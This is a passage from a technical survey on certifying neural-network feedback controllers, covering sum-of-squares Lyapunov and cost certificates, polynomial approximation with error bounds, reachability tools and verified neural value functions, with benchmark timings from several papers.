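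Under these assumptions, the gap ∫(W_d − P_d) tends to zero, and an engineer can compute it at every degree and stop when it is small enough, without knowing V^π. If Jones and Peet's assumptions also hold, the corresponding gap between W_d and subsolutions for all controllers tends instead to the integral of V^π − V*, which is the policy's excess cost summed over Λ and time.

The argument gives no useful rate, because the exponent in the best general bounds on a certificate's degree grows with the number of variables, and every neuron adds a variable. The condition that simplified those bounds also fails for ReLU networks, because the gradient of y(y − z) vanishes at the corner y = z = 0.

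### Stability and the limits of computation

A controller that keeps a robot upright has no natural final time. The usual requirement is asymptotic stability, which means that the system returns to its target and that a small disturbance causes only a small deviation along the way. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is positive away from the target and decreases along every trajectory.

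Korda works in discrete time, where x⁺ = f(x,u) is the next state. He looks for a polynomial V in the state, the input and the neuron values y that satisfies

V(x⁺,u⁺,y⁺) − V(x,u,y) ≤ −|x|² and V(x,u,y) ≥ 0.

Because V may depend on neuron values, it can be a different polynomial of x in each region where the set of active ReLUs is fixed. Summing the first inequality along a trajectory shows that the sum of |x|² over all time is at most the initial value of V, so x must approach zero. V is therefore a supersolution for the infinite-horizon problem with running cost |x|². Replacing |x|² with another nonnegative polynomial cost gives an upper bound on the total of that cost along the trajectory.

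A second programme bounds the effect of a disturbance w on an output of interest v. It requires V to be zero at the origin and to increase by at most −|v|² + γ|w|² per step. If the system starts at the origin, the total of |v|² is then at most γ times the total of |w|². Minimising γ is again a semidefinite programme.

Korda tested the stability programme on random linear systems with random ReLU networks, constructed so that the closed loop was stable. V was quadratic. The solver took the following times on a laptop for networks with one hidden layer:

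| States | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 s | 1.20 s | 3.85 s | 59.04 s |
| 20 | 0.94 s | 10.95 s | 31.77 s | – |
| 30 | 1.38 s | 15.41 s | 59.42 s | – |
| 50 | 45.77 s | – | – | – |

A dash means the modelling software needed more than two hours to set up the problem. The times in the table exclude this set-up, which sometimes took longer than solving the problem. With 10 states and 20 neurons per layer, a network of 30 layers took 16.2 seconds.

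The programme certified every stable system and none of the unstable ones. These results are encouraging about the size of problem the method can handle, but no test combined the largest state dimension with the largest networks. The systems were linear, and none of the networks had been trained on a task. Korda presents the tests as a proof of concept.

He also proved that no method can always succeed. Even for a linear system x⁺ = Ax + Bπ(x) with a ReLU network π and rational coefficients, global asymptotic stability is undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. The proof builds on a 2001 theorem by Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis about systems of the form x⁺ = sat(Dx), where sat cuts each component off at −1 and 1. Two ReLUs reproduce this function exactly:

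sat(z) = max(0,z + 1) − max(0,z − 1) − 1.

An algorithm for ReLU controllers would therefore also decide the older problem. So nobody can compute, from the system and the weights, a polynomial degree that always suffices, because solving the programme at that degree would settle every case. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, add that deciding stability is in general NP-hard even for a network with a single neuron.

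Korda notes that his numerical success neither follows from this theory nor contradicts it. Undecidability concerns the worst instances, and he suggests that analyzing typical instances may suit the problem better.

The finite-horizon bounds above avoid this obstacle. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a policy's cost stays below some number a from every starting state in a closed, bounded set Λ. If it does, there is some margin, so the construction above yields a certified polynomial W that also stays below a, and searching one degree after another eventually finds it. If the cost exceeds a somewhere in Λ, simulations from ever finer grids of starting states eventually find such a state. The two searches can both run forever only if the maximum cost equals a, although either may take far too long in practice.

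Korda also proved a partial converse for stability. If a twice continuously differentiable function Z satisfies Z ≥ |x|² and falls by at least |x|² at every step, then on any bounded region some polynomial satisfies the same inequalities. The proof approximates Z by a polynomial with an error of at most ε|x|². If the closed loop has Lipschitz constant L, the approximation weakens the decrease by at most ε(1 + L²)|x|². Any ε below 1/(1 + L²) (0.2 for L = 2) leaves a positive decrease, and rescaling the polynomial restores the original inequalities.

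This theorem guarantees that a polynomial exists, but not that it has a sum-of-squares certificate, because the inequalities become equalities at the target and Putinar's theorem does not cover polynomials that vanish in the region. For a finite horizon, the small shift in time removes this problem. Korda was also unable to show that exponential stability alone, meaning convergence at a geometric rate, guarantees a function as smooth as Z.

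### Looser descriptions of the network

Tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so tanh networks need an approximate description. Even for ReLU networks, a looser description can make the computation smaller.

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, confine each activation to a sector between two straight lines. If a neuron's input is v and its output is y, the constraint is

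(y − αv)(βv − y) ≥ 0.

For tanh, β is 1. If v stays between −1 and 1, α is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, and if v ranges from −3 to 3, α falls to about 0.33. Yin and colleagues compute these ranges by passing interval bounds from layer to layer. They combine the constraints with a quadratic Lyapunov function for a linear system, using one multiplier per neuron. The main condition is a single matrix inequality with a row for each state and neuron. A feasible solution gives an ellipsoid inside the region of attraction, the set of states from which the system returns to its target.

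Any certificate found this way applies to every network whose activations lie in the same sectors, which can make it too weak. If the region in the running example includes both positive and negative x, the sector for the first ReLU only restricts y₁ to values between 0 and x. At x = 1 this permits u = 0, which leaves the state at 1, so no certificate based on the sectors can give an upper bound below 1, whereas the exact description gave 0.75.

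The sector approach has an advantage when the model is uncertain. Yin and colleagues' second theorem describes unmodelled dynamics, time delays and some nonlinearities with integral quadratic constraints, which limit how a disturbance's output can respond to its input over time. They applied their method to an inverted pendulum and to steering a vehicle with an uncertain actuator. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses a related constraint on differences between pairs of inputs to design and check controllers, and acknowledges that this makes the results conservative.

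Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, combine features of both approaches. They describe ReLUs exactly and tanh units with sector bounds, but keep the polynomial dynamics and allow Lyapunov functions and multipliers of higher degree. Because their method works in continuous time, the decrease condition involves only the current neuron values, whereas Korda's condition also evaluates V at the next step, which may need a second copy of every neuron.

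For a Duffing oscillator controlled by a ReLU network with two layers of two neurons, a degree-4 Lyapunov function proved stability from every starting state. When Newton and Papachristodoulou replaced the cubic spring force with a sector bound, they could verify only a disc of radius 0.2. The discrete-time conditions produced a programme too large to solve. For an unstable three-state system controlled by a tanh network with five layers of five neurons, a quadratic Lyapunov function was enough, and the certified region was close to the true one.

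They then studied an inverted pendulum, again with a network of five layers of five tanh neurons. Their certified region was larger than that of an earlier method based on a linearised model. They found no solution for this problem with either Yin and colleagues' method or Korda's. They also proved stability for every arm length from 0.2 to 0.8 metres, but only in a smaller region, with angles up to 0.1 radians instead of 0.3. In the proofs, they treated the sine in the pendulum's equations as another function confined to a sector.

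Constraints on pairs of neurons can tighten a sector description, but their number grows with the square of the network's size, which offsets much of the computation that the sector description saves.

### Smooth activations, recurrent networks and a balancing robot

An alternative to approximating tanh is to train the network with a similar function that has an exact description. Detailleur and colleagues propose two. The first resembles softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and satisfies

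y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0, y(y − z) = κ

for a small positive constant κ. These are the ReLU conditions with κ in place of zero. The second is κz/√(1 + κ²z²), which levels off at −1 and 1 as tanh does. A network already trained with tanh still needs an error term when the engineer uses these functions to describe it.

The method also extends to recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from one step to the next. The memory becomes part of the system's state. In a test on a mass-spring-damper with two state variables, a degree-4 polynomial proved stability from every starting state.

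Real machines have limited actuators, so a controller can usually stabilise them only from nearby states. Restricting Korda's inequalities to a region Q allows for this, but it also creates a trap. For the unstable system x⁺ = 2x and Q given by |x| ≤ ½, Detailleur and colleagues show that

V = ⅕(x − 2)²(x + 2)²

satisfies both inequalities. V has a local maximum at zero, so it decreases as the state runs away. As with the lower bound that failed when its trajectory left Ω, the argument needs trajectories to stay where the inequalities hold. Existing methods therefore solve a second programme, which looks for a set {V ≤ γ} that lies inside Q. Trajectories cannot leave such a set.

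Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, search for V and the invariant set together. This makes the problem nonconvex, so their algorithm alternates between two groups of unknowns, as Dai and Permenter's does. Each certified set contains the one before it. They tested it on an unstable two-state system controlled by a ReLU network with two layers of five neurons, plus two neurons that limit the output. The network imitated a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. After seven rounds, the certified region was smaller than the region where the original controller's optimisation problem had a solution, but it included some states outside that region.

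*Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to hardware, a small robot that balances on two wheels. The robot's four state variables are position, speed, pitch angle and pitch rate. Its network has ReLU layers of 18, 12 and 6 neurons, and two more neurons that keep the motor voltage within 2 volts. The network was trained on about 2.3 million outputs of a model predictive controller that was too slow for the robot's own computer, a Raspberry Pi.

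A trained network rarely outputs exactly zero at the target, as it must for the target to be a resting point. Detailleur and colleagues therefore adjusted the last layer slightly before verification. The solver then certified local stability and a region of attraction they judged large enough to be useful.

Experiments on the robot compared the network with a standard linear controller in five runs of each task, all starting inside the certified region. When the robot had to stay in place, its typical position error was 1.7 centimetres with the network and 2.8 with the linear controller. When it had to follow a moving reference, the errors were 2.5 and 4.0 centimetres. The network moved the robot more vigorously, with a typical pitch rate about twice as high.

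The certificate applies to a linearised model of the robot, which leaves out the play in its gears and the nonlinear terms in its equations of motion. The experiments show that the network works well on the real robot, but they do not extend the proof to it. The network learned by imitation rather than from a reward, but this does not affect the verification, which uses only the final weights.

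## Third answer: replace the network by a polynomial plus an error interval

An exact description of a network adds a variable to the semidefinite programme for every neuron. A coarser description adds only one for every control input. The engineer finds a polynomial p with

|π(x) − p(x)| ≤ δ for every x in Ω,

proves this bound, and writes the controller as u = p(x) + e, where e is an unknown disturbance between −δ and δ. A certificate that holds for every such disturbance also holds for the network, whose output is always one of the inputs covered. A larger network can make δ harder to prove, but it doesn't enlarge the programme.

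### How the error enters the cost bound

An upper bound on the policy's cost needs a polynomial W with W(x,T) ≥ g(x) and

∂W/∂t + c(x, p(x) + e, t) + ∇W·f(x, p(x) + e) ≤ 0

for all x in Ω, all times up to T and all |e| ≤ δ. If the policy keeps trajectories from Λ inside Ω, then V^π ≤ W. The left side is a polynomial in x, t and e, and a multiplier for δ² − e² confines e to its interval. As for any fixed policy, the search for W is convex.

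The effect of δ is easiest to see when the running cost doesn't depend on the input and f = a(x) + b(x)u. Suppose W₀ is a supersolution for p itself and |∇W₀·b| ≤ G throughout the region. Replacing p by a policy within δ of it raises the residual by at most Gδ, so W₀ + Gδ(T − t) is a supersolution for every such policy. This raises the bound at time 0 by GδT. The constant G measures how much a small disturbance to the input can change the final cost, and it can grow exponentially with the horizon if the system drives neighbouring trajectories apart.

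In the running example, suppose the network's output is −x + e, where the error e stays between −0.05 and 0.05. The closed loop is then dx/dt = x(e − x). For positive x, the right side increases with e, so the final state is smallest when e is always −0.05 and largest when e is always 0.05. From x₀ = 1, the final state therefore lies between 0.4815 and 0.5190, compared with 0.37 to 2.72 when nothing was known about the policy. Enforcing |u| ≤ 1 could not widen the new range.

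A certificate for the upper end starts from

W₀ = ¼(1 + t)²x + ¼(1 − t),

which equals x at the final time. Its residual under u = −x + e is

−¼((1 + t)x − 1)² + ¼(1 + t)²xe.

With e = 0 this is minus a square, so W₀ is a supersolution for p = −x, and its value of 0.5 at x₀ = 1 is exact. For |e| ≤ δ, completing the square shows that the residual is at most ¼(1 + t)δ + (1 + t)²δ²/16 at every x. Adding the integral of this quantity over the remaining time gives a supersolution for every policy within δ of −x. From x₀ = 1 the bound is

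0.5 + 3δ/8 + 7δ²/48.

At δ = 0.05 this is 0.5191, only 0.0001 above the true worst case. Even at δ = 0.2 it is 0.581.

This approach also extends the L1 theorem to tanh networks, which have no exact polynomial description. As with ReLU networks, the extension is an inference from published theorems. The smoothing argument applies to any Lipschitz policy and produces a polynomial W close to V^π whose residual under π is at most −η for some positive η. By Weierstrass's theorem, for any δ > 0 some polynomial p lies within δ of π on the bounded region. Every input p(x) + e with |e| ≤ δ is then within 2δ of π(x), so for small enough δ the residual of W stays negative for all these inputs, and Putinar's theorem guarantees a certificate. For a fixed δ, however, raising the degree of W lowers the bound only to the cost under the worst disturbance, not to the policy's own cost.

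A fixed δ also weakens stability proofs. The system dx/dt = −x + e, with |e| ≤ δ, can settle anywhere within δ of zero, so the certificate shows only that the state approaches a neighbourhood of the target. Proving convergence to the target itself requires an error bound that shrinks to zero there.

### Barrier certificates for networks trained on a reward

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems*, applied the method to safety. They trained a network with a reward that grew with the distance from the unsafe region, replaced the network with a polynomial plus an error interval, and searched for a barrier certificate valid for every error in the interval. Unlike a reachable set computed up to a final time, such a certificate proves safety for all time.

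For one system with two state variables, p was a cubic and δ was 0.05. The first certificate covered only part of the required set of starting states. Yang and colleagues adjusted the barrier until it separated all starting states from the unsafe ones, then retrained the network with a penalty for crossing the barrier in the wrong direction. The retrained network had a valid certificate for the whole starting set.

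They tested 12 systems with two to nine state variables and networks of four or five hidden layers. The full loop took 36 seconds to 1.7 hours and at most three rounds. A further system with 12 variables took 15 hours. Their joint search for the barrier and the largest safe starting set is nonconvex. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combines the same polynomial replacement with neural-network barriers and also handles systems with up to 12 state variables.

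### Proving the error bound

Testing π − p at many points doesn't prove the bound δ, because the error may be larger between those points. A Lipschitz constant limits how much larger. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance and every point of the region lies within r of a sample, then the largest sampled error plus Lr is a valid δ. Suppose L is 2 on the interval from 0 to 1. One hundred evenly spaced samples put every point within 0.005 of a sample, so Lr is 0.01. The same spacing in four variables takes 100 million samples, and r doubles.

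Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, used this argument to replace a model predictive controller with a network. For a chemical reactor with four state variables, an error bound of 0.05 required 6.4 million samples. The largest error in 16,000 later evaluations was 0.0009, so the bound was very conservative. It also depended on an estimate of the original controller's Lipschitz constant, which they obtained from finite differences at 10,000 points. For a neural policy and a polynomial, both Lipschitz constants can be bounded rigorously, though multiplying the norms of a network's layers often gives a large overestimate.

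Bernstein polynomials come with an error bound that needs no sampling between grid points. On the interval from 0 to 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree n is

Σ π(k/n) · C(n,k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from 0 to n and C(n,k) is the binomial coefficient. At each x it is a weighted average of the network's values at n + 1 points, with most of the weight on points near x. If π has Lipschitz constant L, the error is at most L/(2√n). This is safe but weak: for L = 1, an error of 0.001 requires degree 250,000. The corresponding formula in several variables gives more than 1 for the cubic used by Yang and colleagues, so their value of 0.05 must rest on a sharper estimate.

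Interval bounds passed from layer to layer, as in Yin and colleagues' sector method, are fast to compute but ignore how the neurons depend on one another. For x between 0 and 1, they give x − x a range from −1 to 1. A Taylor model keeps more of this dependence by representing each neuron's value as a polynomial in the state plus a remainder interval. After the last layer, the polynomial serves as p and the interval gives δ. Plain Taylor expansion fails at the corner of a ReLU, so *POLAR* (2021) approximates each activation with a one-variable Bernstein polynomial. It also keeps the remainders in symbolic form through linear layers, which slows their growth.

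### The cost of a sharp bend

Even the best polynomial approximates a corner poorly. Sergei Bernstein showed in 1914 that, for large n, the best polynomial of degree n approximates |x| on [−1,1] with a maximum error of about 0.28/n. Since max(0,x) is half of x + |x|, the best approximation to a single ReLU has half that error, about 0.14/n. At degree 2, ½(x + x² + ⅛) stays within 1/16 of the ReLU.

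| Accuracy for one ReLU | Degree needed | Coefficients of a dense polynomial in four variables |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 3,060 |
| 0.001 | about 140 | about 17 million |

The error is proportional to the change in slope at the corner. A network with many slight bends may be close to a smooth curve. A polynomial of moderate degree can then reduce δ until it nears the size of the network's deviations from that curve. A tanh that is not steep is easier to approximate than a ReLU. On [−1,1], each extra degree eventually divides the error for tanh(x) by about 3.4 on average, but for tanh(10x) by only 1.17.

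Good controllers can be steep. In the running example the optimal input jumps from 1 to −1 at x = 0, so every polynomial is wrong by at least 1 near the jump. A uniform δ of 1 would lose most of the information about the policy. The engineer can instead prove an error bound δ(x) that varies with the state and use the multiplier for δ(x)² − e². The interval is then narrow except near the jump, where an input error hardly matters because the speed is xu.

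Accepting a larger δ is often preferable to raising the degree. In the example with p = −x, an error of 0.05 raised the cost bound by only 0.019. But the effect of an error can accumulate over time. Alsmeier and colleagues allowed for an error of 3 newtons in a drone's thrust, which was limited to between −30 and 30 newtons. Over a 30-step prediction, the safety margin for this error removed 31 per cent of the usable altitude range and 37 per cent of the velocity range.

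Another option is to use several polynomials. For example, two linear pieces describe |x| exactly. A single W can cover a piecewise polynomial policy if it satisfies one residual inequality on each piece, so the number of conditions is proportional to the number of pieces. A network with many neurons can have a very large number of pieces, though few may matter in a small region.

### Fitting a new polynomial at each control step

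Reachability tools exploit this by approximating the network only near the states the system can currently occupy. Sherlock, a tool by Dutta and co-authors, approximated ReLU networks by piecewise polynomials with error bounds. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to any Lipschitz network by using Bernstein polynomials.

ReachNN verifies controllers that read the state at fixed intervals and hold the input constant in between. At each reading, it encloses the possible states in a box, fits a polynomial to the network on that box, and bounds the error by sampling. It then uses Taylor models to enclose every motion the system could make until the next reading. The resulting set contains the true reachable set because every input the network could produce lies within the error interval around the polynomial's value.

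A low-degree polynomial can be accurate enough on a small box. For a system with two state variables and a ReLU network, a polynomial of degree one in each variable came within 0.001 of the network's output. ReachNN verified that the system reached its goal, but took 3,184 seconds, compared with 41 for Sherlock. ReachNN also verified the system with a network that mixed ReLU and tanh units, which Sherlock could not handle. ReachNN could not determine whether the system reached its goal when the network had only tanh units.

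Current tools have moved away from fitting one polynomial to the whole network, but they still enclose it between simple functions. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual competition for verifying neural-network control systems. CORA represents sets as polynomial images of a cube. CROWN-Reach bounds the network above and below by linear functions and encloses the motion of the physical system with Taylor models. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the motion, but passes zonotopes, a type of symmetric polytope, through the network. The following times are for instances that at least one of these tools verified, and one that none did.

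| System | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | unresolved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | unresolved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unresolved | no result | unresolved |

A fourth tool, immrax, verified the cruise controller in 0.12 seconds, under the assumption that the network updates its input continuously. JuliaReach ran faster than in 2025, but the other results were much the same.

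The quadrotor result is impressive for a system with 12 state variables and a network with three layers of 64 neurons. It covers five seconds of flight from a limited set of starting states. CROWN-Reach had to divide that set into 1,024 boxes, and JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking it to a hundredth of its width in each of the six uncertain variables. The docking problem has only four state variables, but its controller, trained by reinforcement learning, has two layers of 256 neurons. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the problem's nonlinear safety condition, which ties the permitted speed to the distance from the other spacecraft. None of the competition's networks had more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

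### Making the policy easier to verify

The engineer can also distill the trained network into a polynomial p, by fitting p to the network's outputs, and deploy p itself. The certificate then needs no error interval or proof of how closely p matches the network. A good match still matters for performance, which the engineer can check by comparing a certified upper bound on p's cost with the network's simulated cost. A very simple controller, such as the slow linear backup in Zhu and colleagues' cart-and-pole test, can perform much worse than the network. A polynomial of higher degree might reduce this loss, but it would make the certificate larger.

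Another approach keeps the network but trains it to be easier to enclose. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) replace each observed state during training with a small box around it. They compute a set that contains every action the network could choose from that box, and add a penalty on the set's width to the usual training objective. Training therefore favours networks whose output varies little between nearby states. Such networks have smaller error intervals, and uncertainty grows more slowly when the verifier applies them repeatedly.

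Wendl and colleagues could verify these policies under state perturbations up to nine times larger than for standard training. Training against individual worst-case perturbations improved resistance to the attacks it used, but did not improve the guaranteed performance. For a robot that had to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, four verifiers took the following times:

| Training | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
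|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 423 s | 130 s | not verified | not verified |
| Set-based | 2.0 s | 21 s | 4.5 s | 1,903 s |

On the same task in the 2026 competition, CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 boxes for the standard network and 25 for the set-trained one.

Ten epochs of training on this task took 2.4 seconds with the standard method, 4.4 with a penalty on the action set alone, and 12.4 when the sets also passed through the network that estimates the reward. The penalty can also make policies more cautious. A quadrotor trained with the action penalty reached its target height more slowly, and such policies can do worse than standard ones when perturbations are small or absent.

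Set-based training doesn't itself prove that a policy is safe, so the engineer still has to verify the final network. Wendl and colleagues also trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose dynamics existing verifiers cannot handle. The policy withstood random noise and deliberate attacks better than standard policies did, but they could not compute a guaranteed bound on its performance.

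## Fourth answer: drop polynomials and verify a neural value function

The cost identity used to derive all these bounds holds for any smooth function P. The only reason to make P a polynomial is that semidefinite programming can prove that a polynomial is nonnegative. If another tool can check the same inequalities for a neural network, the network can be the certificate, and neither the dynamics nor the policy has to be polynomial.

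Researchers already train networks, called physics-informed neural networks, to satisfy differential equations such as the HJB equation. The training algorithm samples states, computes the equation's residual at each one, and adjusts the weights to shrink it. A small residual at the samples doesn't guarantee a small residual between them, so a verifier has to bound the residual over the whole region, and a theorem has to turn that bound into a bound on cost.

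### From a small residual to a small excess cost

Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, proves such a theorem for systems dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u with running cost Q(x) + uᵀR(x)u and no final time. The target is x = 0, where f and Q vanish, and Q is positive everywhere else. Let V̂ be a smooth function with V̂(0) = 0 and a local minimum there, and let r(x) be its smallest Bellman residual over all inputs. The input that attains this minimum is û = −½R⁻¹gᵀ∇V̂. Suppose that, for some ε < 1,

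|r(x)| ≤ εQ(x)

on a set {V̂ ≤ c} that does not touch the edge of the region under study. Then, on that set,

|V̂ − V*| ≤ εV* and V^û − V* ≤ (2ε/(1 − ε))V*.

The bound on excess cost follows from how fast V̂ falls along trajectories. Under û, V̂ falls at a rate of at least 1 − ε times the running cost, so V^û ≤ V̂/(1 − ε). Under any other controller that reaches the target, V̂ falls at a rate of at most 1 + ε times the running cost, so V̂ ≤ (1 + ε)V*. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. V̂/(1 + ε) is therefore a subsolution and V̂/(1 − ε) is a supersolution for û, so one network bounds the optimal cost from both sides.

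Jones and Peet needed a region containing every reachable state, but Liu does not, because every admissible controller must eventually bring the state to the target. A trajectory that leaves the set where V̂ is at most its starting value must therefore return, and Liu counts only the cost after its last return. Ignoring the earlier cost cannot increase the total.

For dx/dt = u with running cost x² + u², the value function is x². The estimate V̂ = 1.05x² has residual −0.1025x², so ε is 0.1025. The theorem guarantees an excess cost of at most 23 per cent. The actual excess is 0.12 per cent, because it grows with the square of the error in the input.

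The residual bound must be relative to Q because the horizon is infinite. Liu gives a counterexample to using an absolute bound, with dx/dt = −x, cost x² and |x| < ½. The residual δ·ln 2/|ln|x|| never exceeds δ and tends to zero at the target. But |ln|x|| grows only linearly with time along a trajectory, so the residual decays like 1/t and its integral is infinite, however small δ is. With a finite horizon, an absolute bound is enough, because the downward shift from the proof of the L1 theorem makes up for a slightly negative residual. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) had already used a verified absolute bound to enclose reachable sets described by a neural value function. Liu's claim to be first therefore applies only to the Lyapunov and HJB equations as he states them.

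### How a verifier bounds the residual

Liu used the verifier α,β-CROWN, which accepts any function composed of simple operations it supports. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how it proves that such a function F is positive on a box of states. The verifier encloses each operation between two linear functions that are valid over the range of that operation's inputs. For a ReLU whose input z can be negative or positive, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph over that range, and the lower line is αz for some slope α between 0 and 1.

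The verifier then works backwards from the output. At each operation it substitutes the lower line where the coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative, until only the state remains:

F(x) ≥ a·x + b.

The right side is smallest at a corner of the box, so its minimum is easy to compute. For a residual, the derivatives in ∇V̂ become further operations in the same chain.

If the minimum is not positive, the verifier splits the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half, where the lines fit more closely. For example, if F(x) = max(0,x) − ½x + 0.1 for x between −1 and 1, setting α = 0 gives the lower bound 0.1 − ½x, which falls to −0.4 at x = 1. Splitting at zero makes the ReLU linear on each half, so the minimum on both halves is 0.1. Choosing α = ½ proves the same bound without a split, which is why α,β-CROWN can also optimise these slopes.

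A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. A proof that needs 20 divisions along every axis uses 400 boxes in two dimensions, 160,000 in four and about 10 trillion in ten. Splitting boxes only where the bound fails can greatly reduce these numbers. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which tested a verifier of this type on six systems, still names rapid growth with state dimension as the main obstacle. Adding neurons does not add dimensions to the boxes, whereas each neuron added a variable in the exact polynomial description. However, a larger network takes longer to bound, and its bounds are often looser.

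### The pendulum results

Close to the target, r and εQ both tend to zero, so slack in the verifier's linear bounds looks like a violation. Liu therefore treats a ball of radius 0.1 around the target separately. He subtracts V̂(0) + ∇V̂(0)·x from the network's output, which makes r and its gradient vanish at the target. If Q ≥ m|x|² in the ball and the matrix of second derivatives of r has norm at most 2εm there, Taylor's theorem gives |r| ≤ εm|x|² ≤ εQ. Outside the ball, the verifier checks the residual inequality directly.

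Liu's test system is an inverted pendulum with angle and angular velocity between −1 and 1. The networks have one hidden layer, with output weights fitted by linear least squares. For each network, Liu searched for the smallest ε that α,β-CROWN could verify, using one H100 GPU.

| Hidden units | ε, Lyapunov equation | Time | ε, HJB equation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 23 s | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 27 s |
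| 200 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 32 s | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 28 s |
| 400 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 120 s | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 132 s |
| 800 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 487 s | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 654 s |

At 400 units, the HJB result certifies that the cost of û is at most 0.044 per cent above the optimum at every state in the certified set. That is a tight bound, but the system has only two state variables, and doubling the network to 800 units took five times as long for a modest improvement.

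The guarantee covers û, the controller derived from V̂, but not a policy trained separately on a reward. Liu's theorem for the Lyapunov equation can cover such a policy. The equation is ∇V·F = −ω, and its solution V(x) is the total of ω along the trajectory of dx/dt = F(x) that starts at x. If the residual ∇V̂·F + ω is at most εω in absolute value, V̂ is within a fraction ε of V. If F(x) = f(x,π(x)) is the closed loop of a given neural policy and ω(x) = c(x,π(x)) is its running cost, then V equals V^π, and the theorem gives certified upper and lower bounds on it. This application is an inference from the theorem, and Liu's Lyapunov test used a linear controller.

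The inference needs an asymptotically stable closed loop, a region that the trajectories do not leave, and a policy that incurs no cost at the target. The treatment near the target also uses second derivatives of the residual, so it suits a tanh policy but can fail for a ReLU policy with a bend at the target. V̂ could be a new network or the value estimate that many learning algorithms already train.

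### Neural Lyapunov functions since 2019

Work on stability had combined training and verification several years earlier. In 2019 Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced neural Lyapunov control, which trains a network to be a Lyapunov function by penalising violations of the Lyapunov conditions. A solver then searches the whole region for a state that violates them. Any counterexample is added to the training data, and the loop repeats until the solver proves that none remains.

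Early solvers such as dReal, which handles general nonlinear formulas, were slow, and training needed a good initial controller. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, addressed both problems. They train the controller and a function W together, where W approximates

tanh(a∫₀^∞ |x(t)|^p dt).

The integral is the policy value for running cost |x|^p. It is infinite when the trajectory doesn't converge, so the region of attraction is exactly the set where W < 1. Training samples states on both sides of the current estimate of this boundary and enlarges the region as trajectories from inside it travel further out. Random sampling in high dimensions would miss the region almost entirely. For a cart and pole, the region filled less than 1 per cent of the final training box. A second stage removes the remaining counterexamples.

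The certified regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Verification with α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal on the systems they could verify. For a quadrotor moving in a plane, adding the verifier's bounds to the training loss made the final network five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of ReLU networks instead. Such a network divides the state space into polyhedra and is linear on each one, so the gradient of V is constant there. The program lists all the polyhedra, checks at the corners that V is positive, and uses branch and bound to show that V decreases inside. The closed-loop dynamics are the only nonlinearity left in each check. The times below are for checking a finished Lyapunov function, with a limit of one hour.

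| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 14.7 s | 6.5 s |
| Lorenz system, stable version | 3 | 32.7 s | 11.7 s |
| Two-joint arm with neural controller | 4 | over 1 hour | 143 s |
| Epidemic on six nodes | 6 | 21.8 s | 3.4 s |
| Epidemic on ten nodes | 10 | over 1 hour | about 3 s |

Finding the certificate for the arm, including training, took 3,194 seconds. The ten-state result has limited relevance because the epidemic model has quadratic dynamics and no controller. The largest system with a neural policy had four state variables. These proofs show only that V decreases and do not quantify the cost. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every instance unless P equals NP.

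One of their systems has no polynomial certificate for the whole plane:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂.

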